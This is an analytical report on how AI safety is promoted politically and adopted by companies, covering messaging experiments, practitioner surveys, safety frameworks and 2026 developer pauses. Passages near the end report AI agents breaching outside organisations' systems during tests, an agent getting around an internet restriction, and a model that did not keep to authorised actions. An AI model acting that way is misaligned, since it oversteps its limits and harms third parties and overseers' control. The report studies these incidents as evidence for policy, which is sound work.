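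The best evidence for having Republicans argue for AI safety comes from research on vaccines. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which correct information reduced people's belief that vaccines were harmful, but only when it came from someone in their own party. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. But vaccines had already become a party issue, so each side had learned whom to distrust. Jacobson and colleagues found that early AI policy had no established party cues, and that may still be true of many of its details. A Republican messenger might be less necessary for AI than for vaccines, or might be most valuable now, before opinions harden.

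### An accident and executives' warnings

Campaigners often use smaller tests to choose their words. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

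In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

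An accident can probably persuade people whom executives can't. Someone who suspects Amodei of exaggerating to win favourable rules can dismiss his warning, but the breach happened regardless of his motives. It also gave people something specific to imagine. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

But the tests can't show that the accident made the difference. Engagious gives no group sizes and no scores, and focus groups are normally too small to represent conservatives or liberals. No control group heard a script without the breach. The August script also replaced an argument that AI makes people stupider with one that it dehumanises them, and included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, or the August groups might have been more receptive from the start. A proper test would randomly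 assign conservatives and liberals to one of two scripts, identical except that one quotes the executives and the other describes the breach, and then ask everyone about a specific rule.

Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script (including government testing, incident reports, an off switch and tighter controls on chip exports) whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly and preferred particular measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly. If larger studies confirm these results, advocates could spend less time arguing about human extinction and more time explaining what a rule would do.

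Some conservative men also worried that the United States would restrain itself while China faced no restraints. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. They objected to a rule that applied only to Americans, so a more frightening account of the danger would not have addressed their concern.

### Light bulbs and unwelcome solutions

Research on the environment offers better evidence on how a political label can put people off something useful. In a 2013 study, Dena Gromet, Howard Kunreuther and Richard Larrick gave about 200 Americans $2 to spend on either an ordinary light bulb or a fluorescent one, and told them all that the fluorescent bulb lasted longer and would save money on electricity. When the fluorescent bulb cost more, moderates and conservatives were less likely to buy it with a sticker that said "Protect the environment" than with a blank one. When the two bulbs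 cost the same, nearly everyone bought the fluorescent one, whatever their politics or the sticker.

"AI safety" could work like the sticker for buyers who associate the phrase with Democrats or activists. If so, presenting a safety practice as good business would sometimes persuade them when presenting it as a political cause would not. But the experiment also suggests that labels matter less when a practice costs nothing extra. The participants were also spending just a couple of dollars on bulbs for themselves. A manager who buys an audit spends the company's money and has to justify the decision to colleagues, lawyers and customers, so experiments on managers are better evidence about companies.

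In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied a different effect, which they called solution aversion. People who dislike the proposed solution to a problem become less willing to believe that the problem exists. The researchers asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 22% did when the suggested remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed. Liberals showed the effect in another experiment, where supporters of gun control played down the threat of violent break-ins when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

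Solution aversion might explain why some people who reject a new AI regulator also call the risks speculative. If it does, advocates could win more agreement about the danger by mentioning insurance, liability or private standards before a government agency. That would be a dilemma for advocates who believe only an agency would work. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by describing the same AI risk to everyone and randomly varying the remedy. The July groups are a small reason to doubt it, because their support for the remedies didn't depend on their view of the catastrophic risk.

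Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied whether advocates can persuade opponents by appealing to the opponents' own moral values, a technique called moral reframing. In experiments they published in 2013, conservatives' environmental attitudes were much closer to liberals' after a message about contamination and purity than after one about harm. In 2015 they reported that arguments stressing patriotism increased conservatives' support for same-sex marriage, and arguments stressing fairness increased liberals' support for military spending. They also found that few people write such arguments unprompted, because most appeal to their own values.

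In the August groups, the argument that AI is dehumanising did well with both sides, but slightly better with liberals. It is similar to the obvious moral argument to try on religious conservatives, that machines should not take over what makes people human. The result is a reason not to guess which moral argument will appeal to which party. It doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer, since the groups were small and the script wasn't about purity or God.

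### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people read the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and most of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up. Still, any lasting effect of a single political statement on what people wanted government to do was too small for the follow-up to detect. None of the experiments on AI has repeated a message for months, as a real campaign does.

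In real campaigns, opponents also respond. Earlier research by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on other political issues found that equally strong frames from opposing sides tend to cancel out. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2024 experiment's balanced statement, which combined the optimistic and pessimistic arguments. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement alone, so the optimistic arguments reduced the effect of the pessimistic ones without cancelling it. But one politician made both cases, and did so politely. In a debate over an actual bill, one side would talk about the Hugging Face breach and the other about China, and each would tell voters which party was on its side.

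## Why companies that use AI adopt safety practices

Someone inside a company has to approve the time and money before it tests its AI models, whatever voters think. Staff who do this work think their leaders respond mainly to lower costs, customers' demands and the law. They also say that launching products usually takes priority over the work. Nearly all the evidence comes from people describing their own employers, and companies' publications suggest much less activity than surveys of their staff do. Most of the research covers responsible AI as a whole rather than safety alone, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat catastrophic risks.

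### What practitioners told researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Each study had to involve practitioners directly, usually through interviews, surveys or workshops, so the review left out papers that only proposed a new tool. The researchers read every paper without help from generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

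Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners experience but poor evidence of what causes companies to act. About 80% of the studies included Americans, while only nine included anyone in Asia. Few dealt specifically with generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work.

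Companies seem to have become more organised about responsible AI since 2019. In the earlier studies, testing often depended on one keen employee, who might find a problem by accident. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. From 2023, many practitioners described regular fairness tests, specialised jobs and internal audits. Most of the studies covered different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may be due to who took part. One exception is Vaast's study, based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

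Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than building and launching AI systems. The teams doing it were understaffed and had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that product teams controlled. Some had time only for superficial bias checks. Startups struggled most, because they were trying to survive and rarely had a dedicated team. A study could count towards the 120 even if it covered just a few companies, so the figure doesn't show what share of companies neglect the work. But the problem is probably not rare, since so many research teams heard the same complaint.

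### Four arguments that staff use on their leaders

Practitioners named four things that could persuade their teams or leaders to support responsible AI: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers, and present or expected regulation. These are the practitioners' opinions. Deng and colleagues did not measure how much any of these factors affects what a company does.

Staff can reduce the effort by building a test into work engineers already do. If a fairness check runs automatically whenever someone updates a model, nobody has to find an extra week for it, so a sceptical manager has to agree to very little. But tests that are easy to run are also easy to misuse. In a 2023 study included in the review, Balayn and colleagues found practitioners who applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, and then used the measures they had picked to defend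 the model. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information.

Many practitioners said that one of their main ways of getting money from leaders was to argue that responsible AI supports long-term profit by keeping customers' trust, protecting the brand and lowering the risk of fines and lawsuits. But practitioners in many of the studies also thought this argument was more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, without dealing with the underlying harm. Others chose only the ethical practices that suited their business. For example, a company that sells recruitment software could publish an impressive fairness score for one product and never test the others.

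Customer demand is also a commercial reason to adopt safety practices, but the reward comes sooner and is easier to see. In studies by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford and by Schor and colleagues, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers had visibly asked for it. An employee who can show her manager a contract that depends on an audit doesn't have to argue about what the company's reputation will be in ten years. The weakness of relying on customer demand is that customers ask mostly about risks to themselves.

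Practitioners also used the law to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business, which worked particularly well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Some evidence of the law's influence doesn't depend on people's accounts of their motives. Privacy, the subject with the best-established laws, came first in all four surveys in the review that asked practitioners to rank different concerns. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many said they had learned about it through the EU's data protection law. Other differences between Europe and the United States could explain part of this gap in awareness, such as Germany's tradition of works councils, through which employees take part in company decisions.

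Many of the studies found that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialised jobs and set money aside. A bill in Congress might therefore change what companies do even if it never passes. A company has a reason to start recording incidents now if it expects the FRONTIER Act to become law, though less reason if it expects a veto. When others argue that companies won't wait for Congress, people who want political action can reply that some companies may be acting early because they think Congress will eventually act.

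Legal requirements can produce surface compliance too. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to discrimination law by creating personnel departments and procedures. Courts treated these as evidence that a company was trying to comply, even when its treatment of workers had not changed. Studies of AI in finance, recruitment and healthcare found a similar pattern, in which companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to people with the necessary expertise. Practitioners see this risk in arguments about profit, but legal arguments will not always work better, because a company required to produce a document may do nothing more than produce it.

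### Whom companies consult

Profit and concern for other people can lead companies to adopt different practices, as *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) shows. The study examined why companies consult outsiders and colleagues from other departments when they build AI systems. The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN agencies and campaign groups. These documents mostly recommended consultation as a way to give affected people more power and to discover risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

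The practitioners had mostly commercial reasons. They could choose several, and 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 48% wanted to make the system easier to use and 41% wanted it to fit customers' expectations. Just 11% wanted to give power to the people affected by a system. Only 28% chose legal requirements, but on average those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. The law may therefore matter a great deal to some companies and hardly at all to others.

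Companies consulted the people who mattered to their revenue. Typical users took part in 58% of cases. While 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% involved any of them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to consult that group. For example, if software helps a landlord choose tenants, the landlord is the customer and would probably get to try an early version, but the applicants it rejects would probably never hear from the developer.

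One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and told his managers. He summed up their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". This fits the business case for safety, because harm to other people can cost a company money through bad publicity, but only if journalists find out.

Kallina and colleagues studied one kind of practice, and some of what they counted, such as asking users whether they like a prototype, has little to do with safety. They recruited 99 of their 130 practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their results don't establish why companies test models or report accidents.

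### What product managers do without much encouragement

A product manager decides what a product should do next and coordinates the people who build it. Engineers and ethics specialists often see product managers as the people they have to persuade. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs and interviewed 25 product managers about how they used generative AI. Google paid for the research.

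About 80% of those surveyed said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. The most common was considering and protecting data privacy, at 46.9%, followed by training, at 42.6%. Fewer had tested for bias (30%) or audited an AI tool (25.4%), and only 14.2% had done red-teaming or similar tests. Someone who once took an online course counts towards the 80%, so that figure is a poor measure of how well companies control their AI systems. Red-teaming is closer to what advocates of AI safety usually have in mind.

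Of those surveyed, 37% said a lack of incentives made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it wasn't clear what "responsibility" looked like. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", meaning releasing products. Another assumed that colleagues in other departments had already approved the AI tools he used, but if everyone assumes this, nobody checks the tools.

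Smith and colleagues then compared people whose employers had clear incentives with people whose employers didn't, controlling for company size and industry. Incentives made no significant difference to whether people protected private data or documented their models. However, incentives were associated with more audits, bias tests and red-teaming, all of which need money and other people's time. This suggests that well-intentioned employees can take some precautions on their own, such as keeping customers' records out of a chatbot, but need their employer's support for practices like audits.

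Company policy had the largest association with red-teaming. The odds that someone had done it were about 14 times higher if their employer had a policy on generative AI. The difference in probability is smaller. If 4% of people whose employer had no policy had done red-teaming, for example, 14 times the odds would mean that about 37% of people whose employer had one had done it, or roughly nine times the share. The association also doesn't show that the policy caused the red-teaming, because leaders who already cared about safety may have both written the policy and paid for the tests.

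The product managers mostly saw themselves as following standards that came from above, so the researchers call them guardrails rather than gatekeepers. If the researchers are right, an advocate who persuades a product manager may get some careful use of data but not an expensive test. To get the test, the advocate would have to persuade the senior leaders who set policy and control budgets, and far fewer studies include interviews with them. Deng and colleagues list executives, lawyers and purchasing staff among the people researchers have neglected.

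### What consultancies' surveys add

Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on responsible AI, surveyed senior executives at 1,034 organisations, each with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. According to Channelwise, a trade publication, 42% gave business benefits as the reason for their responsible AI programme, 20% customers' expectations, 16% reducing risk, 14% complying with regulation and 6% social responsibility.

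People still use these figures to argue that companies adopt responsible AI for commercial reasons, but the figures are old. BCG announced the survey in March 2021, in *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, more than a year before ChatGPT and three years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Apart from privacy law and rules for particular industries, executives had no AI law to comply with, so they could hardly have named compliance as their main reason.

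The question also allowed only one answer, although the reasons overlap. Suppose a bank tests its loan model because it would lose money and customers in a discrimination case. Its executive could truthfully choose business benefits, customers' expectations, risk or compliance. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how many organisations the law influenced. Kallina and colleagues let people choose several reasons, and 28% chose legal requirements, but that question was about a different practice, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

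Mills, Duranton and colleagues say in *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* that BCG had already argued that companies should see responsible AI as an opportunity and not just as a way to reduce risk. They report that organisations with more developed programmes were more likely to be seeking business benefits. This could mean that the hope of profit leads companies to do more, or that executives who have already spent money on these programmes describe them as a good investment.

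The same survey gives good reason to distrust executives' accounts of their own progress. Mills and colleagues asked whether each organisation had fully implemented its responsible AI programme, and 35% said yes. When they scored the organisations on 21 more specific questions, they found that 54% of those claiming full implementation had overestimated their progress. The same executives answered both sets of questions, so an outside inspection might have found an even larger gap. BCG also had a commercial interest in this finding, because companies that learned they were behind might buy its services.

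More recently, EY (2025), an accounting and consulting firm, reported that companies with more advanced responsible AI measures were "pulling ahead while others stall". Of respondents, 81% said their company had become more innovative, 79% said it had become more efficient and 54% said its revenue had grown faster. EY links these gains to responsible AI, but they could come from AI itself, or from good management that improves both safety and sales. Profitable companies can also afford more safety staff. To show that the safety measures caused the gains, EY would have to compare similar companies that used AI in similar ways and differed only in those measures. PwC's 2024 survey, which Ganapini and Butalid cite in their business case, has the same weakness because it also relies on executives' opinions.

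### What companies tell the public

Companies look much less active in their own publications. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers chose mainly large companies, with more from industries where AI seemed more likely to affect workers and human rights. They collected annual reports, privacy policies and other public documents, and used a language model to search them for answers to a standard set of questions. People checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

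About 44% of the companies said publicly that they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Far fewer described specific controls. For instance, 12.4% reported a policy to make sure a person oversees AI systems, and 7% reported assessing AI's effects on human rights.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Product staff who say they have adopted at least one practice | 80% |
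| Smith and colleagues | Product staff who say they have audited an AI tool | 25% |
| Mills and colleagues | Executives who say their organisation has fully implemented responsible AI | 35% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Companies that publicly report oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Companies that publicly report any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
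| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Companies that publicly report a policy on human oversight | 12% |

The 80% and 12% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that staff exaggerate. The higher figure counts people who did anything at all, while the lower one counts companies that published one particular policy. The companies also differ, since 40% of the disclosure sample was meant to come from emerging and less developed markets, while most of the product staff worked in the United States, Britain or Canada. A company may test its models thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because its lawyers worry that describing the tests would help someone sue. The language model was also instructed to record an answer only when the document was explicit, so vague descriptions of real practices didn't count.

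Companies may follow safety practices without disclosing them. A summary from Thomson Reuters states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the report it summarizes found only that 72% did not report conducting any. A company can also publish a policy that its staff ignore. Disclosure is therefore best treated as evidence of what companies think is worth telling investors, customers and regulators.

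One result suggests that law shapes what companies do, or at least how they describe it. Only 13% of the companies said that their AI strategy followed a formal governance framework, but 53% of those, or about 7% of the whole sample, named the EU's AI Act. Companies could have named voluntary standards instead, and many that named the Act may have to obey it.

The report is written largely for investors and presents responsible AI as a way to protect their money. Its standard is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is based on human rights and dignity, but in the foreword the foundation's chief executive, Antonio Zappulla, tells investors that the data will help them reduce "financial and reputational risk". People with ethical aims often use commercial language when they address companies, which makes companies' motives hard to study.

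### Why motives are hard to measure

Interviews about why a company adopted a safety practice can miss the moral concern behind it. For example, an employee might think it is wrong for a hiring tool to reject women unfairly, but expect her manager to care more about sales. She tells him that biased software will lose customers. He repeats this to the finance director, who approves a test for bias. A researcher who interviews the finance director will record a commercial motive, but the test may have depended on both the employee's moral concern and her commercial argument.

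Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ali and colleagues found that ethics specialists got resources from product managers by linking their proposals to product quality. Commercial language is therefore common inside companies partly because employees expect it to work. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, since employees may have misjudged their managers or copied one another.

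People adjust the reasons they give to suit whoever is asking. An executive may tell a consultancy that responsible AI increases revenue, tell a newspaper that it reflects the company's values, and tell a regulator that it ensures compliance. All three can be true, and if a researcher makes the executive choose one, the answer may depend more on the setting than on why the company acted.

The business, legal and moral reasons for adopting safety practices depend on each other. Fines for discrimination give companies a financial reason to obey the law, and public anger over a moral issue can reduce sales. Crediting a safety practice entirely to "business" would overlook the legislators and campaigners who made it profitable. Surveys that rank motives therefore can't show whether AI safety needs politics.

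Researchers can learn more by studying what happens when one reason for adopting safety practices changes. For example, they could compare similar companies before and after a large customer starts to demand audits, or before and after a law takes effect in one state but not in its neighbour. They could also run experiments on managers, which don't rely on people's own explanations of why they acted.

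### Experiments on managers

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues reported an experiment in their 2022 paper *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* They randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different possible AI regulations or to receive no such information. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including its ethical side.

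But the same managers became less willing to adopt AI, and planned to spend less on AI software and on training staff to use it. Opponents of regulation could cite this as evidence that rules slow useful technology, while supporters could answer that some uses of AI ought to wait until a company can manage them. The experiment supports practitioners' belief that expected regulation gets managers' attention. However, it measured intentions in an online survey, so it can't show that any manager later paid for a test. It also didn't compare a legal argument with a commercial or moral one for the same practice.

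*The Money or the Morals?* (Mayer, Ong and colleagues, 2019) compared the moral and economic arguments employees use to persuade managers to act on social issues. It found that moral language worked better than economic language when employees connected it to the organisation's own values or mission. This is a reason to doubt that advocates inside a company should always make the business case. Managers at a hospital that promises to put patients first may find it hard to refuse a safety test that an employee describes in those words. But the research wasn't about AI, and many AI safety practices cost more than the causes employees usually raise at work.

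A useful test would combine the two experiments. Researchers could send managers the same red-teaming proposal, with the same price and outside team, and randomly vary whether the covering note emphasizes lost sales, a coming law or harm to the public. They could add a version that names a Democratic or Republican sponsor of the law. The best measure would be whether the company paid for the work, since managers can approve of a proposal in a survey without spending anything.

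None of the studies of companies described above reports whether Republican and Democratic executives adopt safety practices at different rates. Deng and colleagues name regulation, company policy, local culture and demographics as influences on practitioners' awareness of responsible AI, but not political party. Smith and colleagues describe their participants' sex, race, age, country and industry, but not their politics. A Republican executive might reject a practice because it sounds like a Democratic cause, as some conservatives rejected the light bulb with the environmental sticker, or might approve it without thinking about politics because the legal department asked for it. Researchers could start to find out whether party matters by matching executives' public campaign donation records to what their companies test.

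## What AI developers did when laws, competition and incidents changed

Executives give different reasons to different audiences, so how developers responded to changed circumstances may be a better guide to their motives. A developer that acts from conviction is likely to keep a promise that hurts its business, even if nobody can enforce it. One that acts mainly to comply with the law is likely to adopt safety practices when the law requires them and do little more than it requires. One that cares mainly about money is likely to keep the promises that cost little or attract customers and neglect the rest. These motives often lead to the same behaviour, and only a few events since 2023 help to distinguish them.

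### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to President Biden in July 2023. The companies would test models before release, with independent experts taking part, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model, and let outsiders report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study social risks such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer.

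Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which called the promises a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking compliance.

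Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to try to misuse its models. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

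OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The scores also varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but that figure flatters them, because a company that made no image or sound models got full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%. The average was only 34% for letting outsiders report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights. (The paper also gives 22.9% for model weights, but that is impossible given the company scores it reports.)

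Commercial motives seem to explain some of this. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since it also advertises the models. OpenAI earned the point for that but not the one for publishing its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a government institute examine their models, and only they had tested for all the dangers named in the promises.

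The low scores for model weights have a more innocent explanation, because describing security in detail may help a thief. That explanation doesn't apply to flaw reporting, where eight companies scored zero. The researchers were looking for rewards that companies pay to outsiders who find problems, and outsiders need to know about a reward to claim it.

The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because the company worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

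The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The researchers suspect that the promises matched what the first group was already doing. If so, the gap mostly reflects differences that existed before the companies signed the White House commitments. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, attracted the heavier polluters.

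### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 that had appeared in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had not published one.

The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

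Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The third place calls for some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

These grades are harsher than they look because the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best promise on each question.

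Technical difficulty explains some of the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. But the gap between the median (20%) and the best available answers (75%) was largest for governance, where companies could copy other industries. Banks have long had internal auditors, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. That promise requires no scientific breakthrough, so developers more likely left it out because they were reluctant to be bound by it.

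Like the White House scores, these grades measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's company, promised in its framework to share test results, but it released a model called Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document containing them. xAI had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities in an early draft of the framework. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and xAI left the limits out of the final version, published in August. Stelling and colleagues don't show that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4, but anyone relying on the draft would have been misled.

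### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the May 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive. That version got the highest grade, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

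Anthropic said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The company replaced its old promise with regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

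Critics doubted that reports could replace a commitment to stop. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation group, welcomed the extra transparency but told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close behind, because a developer is then most tempted to cut corners. The new policy gave Anthropic a reason to continue in those circumstances.

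Anthropic could have made this revision to protect its profits or because it sincerely believed that pausing alone does no good, so the decision is poor evidence of its motives. It is better evidence that voluntary promises can be fragile. Anthropic had the highest-graded framework, but it gave up its most demanding commitment within nine months of the graded version, before that commitment had forced it to stop anything. The revision coincided with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but the company gave competition as its reason.

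OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure their own risk against their competitors' could lower their standards together. Each company would be following its own policy, and none would have decided that the whole industry should take more risk.

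The law may have given Anthropic another reason to promise less. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a more ambitious framework carries more legal risk. In December 2025, just before that rule took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy. There is no evidence that fear of fines led to the February revision, but legislators who penalize companies for breaking their commitments also need to set minimum requirements for those commitments.

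### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training

Six months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. Hugging Face had reported the July breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then stopped part of the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

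Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By September it had reported four such cases. Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

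OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

People at these companies may simply have been alarmed that their software had attacked another organization. Anthropic's disclosure supports this explanation slightly more than OpenAI's does, because Hugging Face had already publicized the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI identified them. But Anthropic made its disclosure ten days after OpenAI's. By then, any developer that stayed silent about a similar breach risked a much worse scandal if a victim revealed it.

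Fear of lawsuits would also lead a company to pause. After a developer has harmed someone by accident once, it can no longer say it didn't foresee the danger. Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity tests fits this explanation well, since those tests had caused the breaches. But a company worried only about lawsuits would usually say as little as possible. OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, both of which a plaintiff could use.

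OpenAI may have been so open because it had good reason to expect government attention. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. By October, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) listed state attorneys general, two federal regulators and congressional committees among those investigating alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. A company that reports its own failure and stops some training can ask for milder treatment than one that waits to be investigated. No law ordered these pauses, but a company can act early in the hope of preventing or influencing one.

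The companies' plans to sell shares could have favoured either a pause or a quick release. Another breach during a share offering would have been disastrous for them, but investors also want growth, and a postponed product earns nothing. We can therefore infer little about the companies' financial motives from the decision to pause. GPT-6.1 is a special case because its fault mattered directly to customers. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts needs to know that the agent will do only what it was told, so OpenAI had commercial grounds to hold the model back even if nobody there was thinking about catastrophe.

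The companies most likely had a mixture of these motives. The pauses were short, covered only part of each company's work, and came after real breaches, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for long because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone. They do show that a developer may stop work without having promised in writing to do so. They also fit Anthropic's argument about competition, because pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its main competitor has paused at about the same time.

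A better test of conscience would be a fault that only the developer could discover, that threatened people other than its customers, and that would be expensive to fix. If the developer disclosed the fault and paused, fear of exposure would be a poor explanation. But the public would rarely hear about developers that kept quiet, so a list of such disclosures would make developers look more conscientious than they are.

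### Which practices came before the law

Frontier developers published safety frameworks before any American law required them. Anthropic did so in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. California passed SB 53, the first state law to require such a framework, in September 2025.

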